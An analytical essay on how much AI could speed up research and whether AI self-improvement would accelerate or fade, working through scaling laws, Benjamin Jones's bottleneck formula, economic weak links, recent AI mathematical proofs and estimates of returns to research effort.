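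The essay *Limits to Learning* argues that a shortage of data will limit any intelligence, however fast it thinks. Like Chollet, it attributes human achievements to accumulated culture, and it concludes that machines will also have to gain new knowledge by slow trial and error. It asks whether a scientist would rather have a far higher IQ or immediate access to every research paper from the next fifty years.

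Its technical support comes from scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's errors to its size and the data it learns from. In the version Frank uses, the effect of data is:

**prediction error = E + B ÷ (amount of data)^β**

E is the error that would remain even with unlimited data, because nobody can predict language perfectly. B and β describe how quickly the rest, the avoidable error, falls as data increases. If β is 0.3, each halving of the avoidable error takes ten times as much data, so a model that trained on 10 trillion words would need 100 trillion for the first halving and 1,000 trillion for the second.

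People don't write fast enough to keep that up. The world publishes 3.3 million science and engineering articles a year. At 5,000 words each, they contain about 16.5 billion words, so adding 10 trillion would take around 600 years. People write far more outside science, but much of it is private or repeats what models have already learned. Developers who rely on human text alone therefore face this limit, although better training methods can get more from the same text by lowering B or raising β.

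The essay treats AlphaGo Zero as an exception because self-play gave it all the data it needed. Mathematics is now another exception. A model can propose a proof and a program such as Lean can check every step, so correct proofs become new training material without a person having to write them. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, which reduced the amount that later learners would have to study.

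Checked proofs and self-play get around the shortage of human text because failed attempts do little harm. The essay also underestimates how easily machines can test changes to themselves. It warns that an AI system that modified its own code by trial and error could destroy itself, but a system can try a change on a copy and delete the copy if it fails. The essay also doubts that weights are much easier to modify than brains, but in November 2026 Zvi reported in *AI #193* that OpenAI's Astra could directly and usefully edit the weights of language models.

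The argument is much stronger where the answers depend on the outside world. Patel notes that a machine can practise a task intensively only if the task is repeatable as well as checkable. Fallah and colleagues note that agents at work usually get only one attempt at each real situation. A company can't relaunch the same product a thousand times to find the best price. Simulations allow repetition, but Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, and that a learner has to keep correcting its approximations. Their objection applies less to proofs, which can be checked exactly.

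Machines can also collect data by running experiments, which weakens the essay's choice between a higher IQ and fifty years of papers. That choice assumes the papers would still take fifty years to produce, whoever did the research. A thousand copies of a model could direct a thousand laboratories and share every result, if someone paid for the equipment. This would save the most time in fields where experiments can run in parallel, such as testing many candidate materials, and much less where each experiment depends on the result of the last or where a single experiment takes years.

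## Calculating how much faster research could go

A thousand laboratories working in parallel would speed up some parts of research but not others, so a forecaster has to combine the two to estimate the overall pace. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) does this for a lab trying to make as much progress as possible on a fixed budget. Its formula takes three inputs: the share of research tasks that machines do, how well they do them, and how much the slow tasks hold back the rest.

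### The three inputs

Jones treats research as a set of tasks, such as choosing a question, running an experiment and analysing the data. People can do all of these tasks, and machines, including microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, can do some. The tasks depend on what counts as progress. Working out the shape of one protein takes few tasks, developing a drug for one cancer takes many more, and lengthening people's lives takes more still.

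He measures how good machines are by what they achieve per dollar. If a dollar buys 5 solved problems from a person and 20 from an AI system, the system has a fourfold advantage. A lab leaves a task to people as long as they achieve more per dollar, so an AI system that could do the task but costs too much doesn't add to the share of tasks done by machines.

The bottleneck parameter θ (theta) determines how the speeds of separate tasks combine into an overall pace. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, and a machine does one of them 100 times as fast while the other goes at its old pace. The overall pace is an average of 100 and 1, and each value of θ gives a different kind of average.

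| θ | Kind of average | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 50.5 |
| 0 | Geometric | 10 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 1.98 |
| Far below −1 | Close to the slowest task | Close to 1 |

If the fast task became infinitely fast, the first two averages would grow without limit, but the harmonic average would never exceed 2. Jones considers only values of θ below zero, where infinite speed at some tasks can't make up for slowness at others.

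### What infinitely good machines could add

Wages make up about two thirds of research spending in US and OECD statistics, so Jones assigns the other third to machines. He supposes that machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, while people do theirs as before. If θ is −1, research speeds up by a factor of 2.25.

The gain is the product of two equal factors. With θ at −1, a project behaves like a series of sequential steps, and a lab that divides its money well spends a third of its budget and a third of its time on the machines' tasks. Once those tasks take no time, the project takes two thirds as long, which makes it 1.5 times as fast. The lab can also move the machines' third of the budget to the people's tasks, which then have 1.5 times as much money and go 1.5 times as fast. Together, the two factors make the project 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast.

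AI covers only some of what machines do in a lab, because much of the non-wage spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments. If AI covers half of the machines' tasks, it accounts for a sixth of the budget. Perfecting AI would still leave five sixths of the project unchanged, and the gain falls to a factor of (6/5)², or 1.44.

Machines could also take over tasks that people do now. If infinitely good machines took over a quarter of those tasks, people would keep half of the original project (three quarters of their two thirds), and research could go up to 4 times as fast. If the machines took over 90 percent of those tasks, people would keep a fifteenth of the original project, and research could go up to 15², or 225, times as fast.

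All these cases follow one rule. Call the part of today's spending that goes on tasks the perfect machines don't do the remaining share. Then:

**maximum gain = (1 ÷ remaining share)^(1 − 1/θ)**

The exponent is 2 when θ is −1. The table adds a weaker bottleneck and a stronger one.

| What infinitely good machines do | Remaining share | θ = −0.5 | θ = −1 | θ = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.7 | 1.44 | 1.3 |
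| All of today's machine tasks | 2/3 | 3.4 | 2.25 | 1.7 |
| Those and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 8 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Those and 50% of human tasks | 1/3 | 27 | 9 | 3.9 |
| Those and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 3,375 | 225 | 30 |

The gain of 225 requires perfect telescopes and centrifuges as well as perfect AI. If AI takes over 90 percent of the human tasks but half of the spending on machines still goes on equipment that AI can't improve, the remaining share is a fifteenth for human tasks plus a sixth for equipment, or about 23 percent. The maximum gain then drops to about 18, and equipment is the main bottleneck because people do so little of the work.

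### Why a tenfold gain takes about half of the human tasks

Economic growth was 10 to 20 times as fast after the Industrial Revolution as before 1700, so Jones defines "transformative" AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast. With θ at −1, a tenfold gain is possible only if people's share of tasks falls below 1/√10, or about 32 percent. That share starts at 67 percent, so machines must take over about 53 percent of people's tasks. If they take over exactly half, the maximum gain is ninefold, however much the machines improve.

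Past that point, the machines no longer need to be close to perfect. Jones assumes that machines do half of all research tasks today. If they took over 60 percent of the human tasks, they would have to be about 100 times as good as today's machines to reach the tenfold gain. If they took over 80 percent, they would have to be about 10 times as good, and if they took over all of them, only about 4.4 times.

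If machines took over every task without getting any better, research would speed up by a factor of only 2.25. Machines that do half the tasks for a third of the money already do them four times as cheaply as people would. Full automation extends that advantage to the other, slower half of the project. If machines were only just worth using, extending them to every task would bring no gain.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, a tenfold speedup. He imagines millions of AI geniuses in a data centre, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In Jones's model with θ at −1, all of them together couldn't produce that speedup if more than half of biologists' work has to happen outside a computer.

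The calculation gives only the first jump in the pace, and whether the gain lasts depends on the knowledge feedback φ. Suppose a field grows at 2 percent a year, AI suddenly multiplies its pace by ten, and nothing else about its research changes. Growth jumps to 20 percent a year. If φ is 0, it falls back to 2 percent after 45 years, when the field has ten times as much knowledge as it had at the jump. The fall takes 30 years if φ is −0.5 and 90 years if φ is 0.5.

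A gain far below tenfold could still greatly raise output per person if it lasted. Productivity growth of 1.8 percent a year multiplies output per person about 15-fold over 150 years. Raising that rate by a factor of 1.44, the smallest gain in Jones's examples, gives growth of about 2.6 percent a year, which multiplies output per person about 47-fold over the same period.

### Whether the bottleneck parameter holds for machines

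Jones takes his value of θ mainly from his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated how the results of joint work depended on who took part, separately for each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Their estimates of θ were below zero in every field, with a median of about −1, which means that a weak member lowers a team's results more than a brilliant one raises them.

That study varied the people on a team, and Jones applies its result to machines. The same principle may hold, but the differences in ability are much larger. One scientist may have ten times the impact of another, while a computer can do some calculations millions of times as fast as a person. A formula that fits the differences between scientists could be badly wrong when applied to machines.

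Jones says that inverting a large matrix by hand for a single statistical analysis would take him his whole life, while his computer does it in a minute. If that means forty years, the computer is about 21 million times as fast, but economics hasn't sped up nearly that much. Telescopes and microscopes also far outdo the human eye, but they haven't sped up science to the same degree. In computing, Amdahl's law gives θ a value of exactly −1, because the time a program takes is the sum of the times its parts take.

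The matrix example rules out an arithmetic average but can't narrow θ any further. Suppose such calculations make up 1 percent of a research project. Doing them 21 million times as fast would speed up the project by only about 2 percent if θ were −1, 3 percent if it were −0.5, and 18 percent if it were 0. Nobody could tell these gains apart by looking at the history of economics, but the three values of θ lead to very different forecasts for machines that do most of the work.

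The choice also matters in models of science. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into four stages: finding a question, having an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. They multiply the productivity of the stages together, so a tool that makes researchers ten times as productive at design makes the whole process ten times as productive. If the stages instead took equal time and happened one after another, the same tool would speed up the process by only 29 percent.

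Labs can also rearrange their work around a bottleneck. For example, when simulated crashes became cheap, car designers could learn more before building a prototype. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that in AI research, thinking and computing power can replace each other more easily than economic estimates from other fields suggest. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of the essay added that the ratio of computing power to labour has changed by many orders of magnitude, yet neither has become a hard limit, as one would expect if the bottleneck were strong.

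A commenter on the LessWrong version answered that the relative price has changed by orders of magnitude too. If computing becomes 100 times cheaper relative to wages and θ is −1, a lab should buy ten times as much computing per researcher, and the ratio of its computing bill to its wage bill should fall to a tenth of what it was. With θ closer to zero, that spending ratio would stay nearly the same. We therefore can't infer θ from the ratio of computing to labour without comparing it with prices.

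A θ of −1 is a reasonable starting point for labs that keep their present methods. It is much less certain for labs that have years to redesign their work around machines, so a forecaster should try several values. Jones suggests measuring θ directly by varying how well people and AI systems do each part of a real research project and seeing how the result changes.

### Weak links in the whole economy

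Even very fast research in one field may do little for the economy if other tasks remain slow. The growth economist Charles Jones calls these slow tasks "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

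The idea goes back to a 1993 model that the economist Michael Kremer named after the rubber O-ring in the space shuttle Challenger. The failure of that one part destroyed the shuttle, however good the other parts were. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Charles Jones also points out that US income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electrification, engines and computers transformed life, and several automated part of research, yet none visibly changed that rate, though it might have fallen without them.

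Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, so an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2 percent richer. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl report a similar calculation for cognitive work. If it accounts for a third of the economy, automating all of it without limit would raise output by 50 percent. Benjamin Jones's hypothetical lab gets the same 50 percent gain from perfecting a third of its tasks, before it reallocates the money it saves.

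AI might speed up research on software and batteries but do little for research on nursing or house building. The slow industries would then hold back average growth, just as slow tasks hold back each research project. Benjamin Jones calls this combination a "double bottleneck".

Jones and Tonetti (2026) put the weak links into a growth model and fitted it to US history in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. But if machines had done only their 1950 tasks through 2023, 87 percent of the growth in US business productivity over that period would not have happened. Better machines helped mostly because they kept spreading to new tasks, which supports Benjamin Jones's conclusion that the share of tasks machines can do matters more than how well they do a few of them.

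They then ran the model forward under two assumptions about automation. If automation continues as it has in the economy as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If every industry instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. Charles Jones summarized the result in slides for a 2026 talk: "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" In both cases new ideas lead to more automation, which leads to more new ideas, but growth explodes only after machines have taken over the last weak links.

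Both forecasts depend on knowing which tasks machines took over in each decade. Charles Jones and Tonetti got these data from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and call this their "heroic measurement". They warn that their numbers may change.

### Replies to the weak-links argument

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of the model but disputes its timing. The model assumes an elasticity of 0.2, which corresponds to a θ of −4, so any task still left to humans severely limits growth. But once machines can do every task that growth requires, human slowness no longer limits it, whatever the value of θ. The blogger expects robots to match a typical person at general labour by about 2030, and growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the model's fastest scenario. The weak links remaining after 2030 would be things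 like energy supply.

Charles Jones expects some tasks to take decades to automate, such as calming a confused dementia patient at night or rewiring an old building. Bayesian Investor thinks machines will do better than people at whichever of these tasks growth depends on. They therefore disagree more about what robots will be able to do than about economics, and good evidence on how quickly robots learn unfamiliar physical work would do more to resolve the disagreement than a better estimate of θ.

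In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) questions how the model treats invention. A new idea in the model raises productivity at every task in a preset pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the tasks that hold them back, because those offer the largest profits. Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers could grow as fast as companies invested in them, which would remove the main drag in the model, the slow growth of human labour. Coey admits that suggesting these changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

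Past gains from automation may also understate later ones. According to *Workflows and Automation*, people who do one task often get better at related ones. A biologist who studies her own microscope slides, for example, may learn from them which experiment to try next. She might keep studying them even after a machine could do it for her, so automating the first few tasks in a related group adds little. Automating the rest adds much more, because the lab no longer needs her to stay in practice. If much of research works like this, slow gains so far are weak evidence of slow gains later.

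These replies give reasons to expect machines to remove weak links sooner than past automation would suggest, but each weak link still slows research until it is removed. Forecasting how soon that will happen requires looking at particular fields, because the tasks left to people differ enormously between them.

### What AI had done for scientific papers

Benjamin Jones expects enormous gains from AI where thinking makes up nearly all the work, as in pure mathematics or software design, and modest ones where experiments take up much of it, as in drug development or particle physics. The broadest evidence on science so far comes from older kinds of AI. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) compared papers that used AI with papers that didn't, in a sample of over a million published between 2004 and 2024. They counted a paper as creative if it was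 both novel and widely cited. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to be among the most creative tenth.

That is a large difference, since an average paper has a 10 percent chance of being in the top tenth. Scientists who applied existing AI tools did best at combining known ideas in unusual ways. Those who adapted AI to their own problem were more likely to introduce new terms that others adopted. This fits the earlier argument that a machine trained on a wide range of research can help specialists find combinations they couldn't see alone.

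The study can't show that AI caused the difference. Able or well-funded scientists may have adopted AI sooner, and papers that used a fashionable method may have attracted more citations. Even if AI did improve the papers, that wouldn't show that it made research faster. The study also included only papers that could be scored on ten years of citations, so its results tell us little about today's language models.

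Ding and colleagues also cite work by Hao and others, who found that scientists using AI published more papers and received more citations, while science overall covered a narrower range of topics. If many labs use similar tools to look in the same places, science as a whole will gain less than each lab does.

### Where trials take calendar time

AI has made great progress on the early tasks in drug research. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has said that designing a drug takes ten years on average and that AI might cut this to months or even weeks. In a 2026 talk, Benjamin Jones compared research to walking down a corridor of closed doors. A system like AlphaFold can suggest which door to open, but that is often the beginning of a project. Researchers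 still have to find a compound that works, then test it in cells, animals and people.

The most advanced case is rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI. On September 9, 2026, the company gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the last large test before approval. The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI (*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, 2026). The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

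If AI cut the time needed for everything before Phase 3 to zero, a drug that used to take ten years to develop would still take three or four, so development would be at most about three times as fast. The actual maximum speedup is lower, because earlier trials also have to follow patients for months or years.

Jones's formula is too optimistic when the bottleneck is calendar time. His 2.25-fold gain is the product of two factors of 1.5, and one of them comes from moving money to the slow tasks. A lab can pay for more clinics and recruit patients faster, but it still has to wait a year to see how a lung disease progresses over a year. If calendar time is the only limit, a lab that perfects a third of its project speeds up by a factor of 1.5.

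The same formula may underestimate how many drugs arrive each year, since companies can run many trials at once. If AI helped them choose candidates so that one in five succeeded instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs. Each trial would still take as long as before, so the first drugs would still take years to arrive. Anyone forecasting medical progress therefore has to specify whether they mean the wait for each treatment or the number of treatments that eventually appear.

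A bottleneck can also persist because new tools create new tasks for people, as happened in particle physics. In a discussion of Benjamin Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall points out that computers vastly improved some of the field's most important tasks, yet people still do a large share of the work. Machines can keep taking over tasks without their overall share rising much if each new instrument needs people to build it, run it and interpret its results.

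### Where reasoning is nearly the whole task

Mathematics has no patients to follow and no accelerator to build, and in autumn 2026 AI systems proved three of its most famous conjectures within about two months:

- **The Unique Games Conjecture.** OpenAI released a proof on October 6, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The result implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing.
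- **The Riemann hypothesis.** The proof by Claude and Levent Alpoge followed in November.
- **VP ≠ VNP.** Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on November 23, as Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The question, open since the late 1970s, concerns two similar formulas for a square table of numbers. Computers can work out one of them, the determinant, quickly even for large tables. The proofs show that for the other, the permanent, the number of additions and multiplications grows too fast for this.

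These results fit well with Jones's 2025 prediction that superintelligence could enormously multiply progress in a field like this one. They also count against the view that AI can only rearrange what people have already done. In March 2026, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl suspected that there were limits to AI's ability to find truly creative solutions. But Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction.

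We can't calculate how many times faster mathematics now goes from three famous proofs. Jones's formula gives progress per dollar, so a fair comparison would need to include the cost of the computing and of every failed attempt. Some of the burst may also come from a backlog. Suppose a field has 200 well-known open problems, of which people solve ten a year, and a new machine can solve 60 of them. It might solve all 60 in its first year, but then it could solve no more until people posed new problems or its developers improved it. An estimate based on the first year would greatly overstate the lasting gain.

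The formula also becomes very sensitive to the share of work left to people when that share is small. With θ at −1, perfect machines could make mathematics up to 400 times as fast if people still account for 5 percent of the work, and up to 10,000 times as fast if they account for 1 percent. A forecaster would have to know exactly which tasks remain for people, and in mathematics one of them is understanding the results.

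### When human understanding becomes the scarce input

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027 because of this problem. The programme committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each paper now needs a video of one of its authors explaining the work. Authors may submit at most five papers, which are public and carry their names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

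In November 2026, the public list *STOC 2027 Submissions* showed 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous conferences. If there were still as many reviewers, each with the same amount of time, every paper would get about half as much attention as before. We can't tell from the count how many of the extra papers AI wrote, or whether they are any good. But the increase fits the pattern in Jones's model, where speeding up one task leaves the next one as the bottleneck.

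Programs like Lean can take over some of the reviewers' work, but they can't show why a proof works or which other problems its methods might solve. A person reading at the average speed for ordinary prose would need about six working years to read Anthropic's first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis and 53 hours to read the shortened version, assuming ten words a line. Understanding the proof would take much longer, because people read formal mathematics more slowly than ordinary prose.

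How much this slows mathematics depends on what counts as progress. If the aim is to establish which statements are true, a checked proof is enough, even if nobody understands it. Engineers can often use the result without following the proof, and machines can build on one another's proofs without waiting for people to catch up. But if the aim is for mathematicians to understand their subject, they have to learn every new result, and they take in about 20 bits a second. AI could write better explanations and find shorter proofs, but mathematicians would still need time to learn them.

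## Deciding whether self-improvement would speed up or fade

A machine that finds a better way to train AI systems helps to build a better researcher, which can then look for the next improvement. Good's intelligence explosion relies on this loop. Proving a famous conjecture doesn't have the same effect, because the machine is no better at mathematics afterwards unless its developers train it on the proof. The loop speeds up only if each improvement increases the ability to find further improvements by more than it increases the difficulty of finding them.

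### The condition for acceleration

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software. If a new method lets developers do the same work with half the computing power, A has doubled. The idea production function, with an exponent added for duplicated work, then reads:

**gain in A per year = ν × A^φ × (research effort)^λ**

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra effort helps. Doubling effort doubles progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5, because researchers partly repeat one another's work.

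Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so research effort grows in step with A and we can write A in its place:

**gain in A per year = ν × A^(φ + λ)**

After A doubles, the next doubling requires twice as large a gain, while the yearly gain is 2^(φ+λ) times as large. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−φ−λ) times as long as the last, which makes it faster if φ + λ is above 1 and slower if it is below 1.

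Forecasters usually express the same condition in terms of the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In steady growth, r equals λ ÷ (1 − φ), so it is above 1 exactly when φ + λ is above 1. The table assumes that λ is 0.5 and that the first doubling takes a year.

| | φ = 0.3 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
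| Each doubling, compared with the last | 15% longer | The same | 13% shorter |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.5 years | 1 year | 3.4 months |
| Time for all ten (a thousandfold gain) | 20 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |

If φ is 0.3, progress never stops, but its percentage rate keeps falling. If φ is 0.7, the formula gives an infinite number of doublings within 7.7 years. No real system could do that, so φ or λ would have to fall before then.

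Forecasters need to estimate the initial speed of self-improvement as well as r, because r doesn't determine that speed. If the first doubling took a month instead of a year, ten doublings would take about 20 months even with r at 0.7. A fading loop could therefore still transform AI within two years.

### What removing the burden of knowledge would change

In Benjamin Jones's growth model, φ equals the effect of existing technology on the supply of ideas (χ) minus a term for the burden of knowledge. Suppose χ is 0.7 and the burden term is 0.4, so that φ is 0.3 for human researchers. Machines that copy what their predecessors learned would avoid the burden and have a φ of 0.7. If λ is 0.5, that change alone would make self-improvement speed up instead of fade.

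If χ is 0.3 and there is no burden, copying does not change φ and the loop still fades. Copying could also lower λ, since identical systems may all try the same idea. If λ fell from 0.5 to 0.25 while φ rose to 0.7, r would be 0.8 and the loop would fade despite the higher φ.

Estimates of r come from periods when people did the research, so they include whatever burden those people faced and may be too low for machines. Any underestimate is probably smaller for AI research than for mathematics, because AI is a younger field with less old material to master.

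### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers count how many times efficiency doubled over some period and divide by the number of times research effort doubled. The research group Epoch AI found about 1.4 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of effort in image recognition. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) of Forethought took 1.2 as their middle estimate for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If λ is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency would take 68 percent longer than the last when r is 0.4, and 22 percent less time when r is 3.6.

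Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that r is about 1 for language models. They use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others that efficiency triples every year, and assume that research effort, a mix of staff and computing power, also triples. Other estimates of efficiency growth would give very different results.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the estimate comes from | r if research effort triples each year |
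|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Basic training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Basic training of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Basic training, the 2024 estimate | 1 |
| 6-fold | Comparison of models across benchmarks, 2025 | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | All methods combined, a 2026 estimate | 2.1 |

The sixfold figure is from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which put models that had taken different tests on one scale. The two lowest figures are from Gundlach and colleagues.

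Research effort is also hard to measure. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the same efficiency gains imply a lower r. The calculation also works only when growth is steady, so it becomes least reliable when a self-improvement loop starts to accelerate.

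### How much better AI adds to research

The simple condition assumes that doubling efficiency doubles research effort. As long as people still do part of the work, effort rises by less. Cunningham and colleagues therefore break the loop into three links and multiply their strengths:

**r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1**

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one measure of capability. In past models, each doubling of efficiency raised the score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the self-improvement loop sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, which means an increase of roughly 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

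The evidence they found falls short of that. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's help to engineers was still hard to detect. Anthropic staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even if it were accurate, the productivity gain would be only 9 percent per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by about half. In the earlier example with φ at 0.7, each doubling would take about 1 percent longer than the last, instead of 13 percent less time.

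This result depends on the choice of r. If efficiency grows sixfold a year and effort threefold, the threshold drops from 15 percent to a little over 9 percent, almost exactly the estimated gain. If efficiency grows tenfold instead, the threshold drops to about 7 percent, and the loop would already sustain itself. The calculation therefore doesn't rule out acceleration, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise as models take over more of the research.

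A single measure of research effort also fails to distinguish AI systems that are cheaper to run from those that are more capable. If a system can't design a useful experiment, running a thousand copies of it won't help. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises earlier models for merging efficiency with capability, and derives its conditions for an intelligence explosion from how fast AI takes over research tasks, which forecasters can already observe.

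### Whether experiments stop the loop

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. If hardware stayed fixed, better software would supply more automated researchers, but they would have to share the same number of chips.

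Suppose a lab's chips can run either 100 full-size training experiments a year or 10,000 at a hundredth of the size. If small experiments reliably predict what happens at full size, a growing number of AI researchers can put the 10,000 to use. If only full-size experiments are informative, the lab gets 100 useful results a year, no matter how many researchers it has.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which case is closer to reality. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which measures how easily a lab can replace one with the other when their prices change. Their first model suggested that labs can replace computing power with labour quite easily, so the loop could continue. Their second model accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments and gave an elasticity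 close to zero, equivalent to a value far below −1 for Jones's bottleneck parameter, θ. In that case, extra thinking would achieve almost nothing without more chips. The data on labs' spending and wages were too thin to decide between the models.

Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency had improved faster for large models than for small ones. This adds to the case for a bottleneck, because it suggests that many new methods help only with more computing power. In the extreme case, better methods would soon stop helping a lab that couldn't add computing power. However, computing power grew throughout the period, so developers had little reason to look for methods that suit a fixed supply, and they might find some if they had to.

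Forethought, which thinks labs can rearrange their research around scarce chips, would expect AI to choose experiments better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability on eight open-ended problems typical of AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model so that differences in coding skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Each run could use up to 40 hours on a high-end H100 chip and last up to 120 hours.

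Claude Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best human attempts with 2.3 times less computing (95 percent interval, 1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and a run by Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's average run. If experiments were the only input to research and λ were 0.5, using computing 2.3 times as efficiently in experiments would speed up progress about 1.5 times.

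For the loop to accelerate, this advantage has to keep growing fast enough. If software efficiency grows sixfold a year, it doubles 2.6 times a year. With r at 1, the useful output of a fixed stock of experimental chips would have to double at least that often. In *TasteVal*, the leading models' advantage in computing has doubled every three months since December 2025, or four times a year, which would be enough. But their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no change in trend, which would be far too slow.

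Both trends can be real. Scores tend to level off late in a run, so a model that does slightly better overall may pass the expert's final score much earlier. A forecaster would need to know which trend holds in a working lab, where researchers also choose the problem and experiments can be thousands of times larger.

### Yudkowsky's case for rising returns

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates the problem with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron that split an atom led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons came from slower decays. Without those late neutrons, a reaction with the same average of 1.0006 would have doubled every tenth of a second.

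The reactor example shows why the length of each cycle matters as well as the return. An AI company's gains may compound slowly if it has to wait for new chip factories, but it can reinvest them almost at once if it can improve its software on existing chips. Yudkowsky expects an explosion to come from fast cycles of this kind.

Yudkowsky's evidence that returns are high enough comes from human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently didn't become drastically harder to produce. People then invented farming, science and computers, but couldn't use any of the gains to enlarge or speed up their own brains. An AI system could use its gains to improve its own mind, so he expects its growth to be much faster than ours.

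The point about reinvestment is sound, and we can use the condition to calculate how much reinvestment helps. If φ is 0.3 and the number of human researchers stays fixed, each doubling takes 62 percent longer than the last. Letting research effort grow with A reduces this to 15 percent, which is a large improvement but still not acceleration.

The evolutionary evidence is weaker. Yudkowsky calls his comparison of the two intervals "incredibly oversimplified". Natural selection doesn't search for improvements as researchers do, and a million years of it doesn't measure research effort. The evidence is also subject to a selection effect, because only a species whose brains improved could ask the question. The fossil record counts against the view that each gain in intelligence takes ten times as much work as the last, but it can't distinguish an r of 0.7 from an r of 1.7.

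### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad focuses on how long the growth would have to last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), he takes the hypothesis to mean that machines improve at an accelerating rate until they exceed people by about as much as people exceed mice. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level in just under 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that such unusual claims need correspondingly strong evidence, and that their defenders haven't supplied it.

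He uses population growth to warn that a feedback loop can accelerate for decades before something outside the model stops it. A well-known model from 1960 fitted the accelerating growth of the time and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The population is now about eight billion, and the United Nations projection he cites levels off at around 11 billion in 2100.

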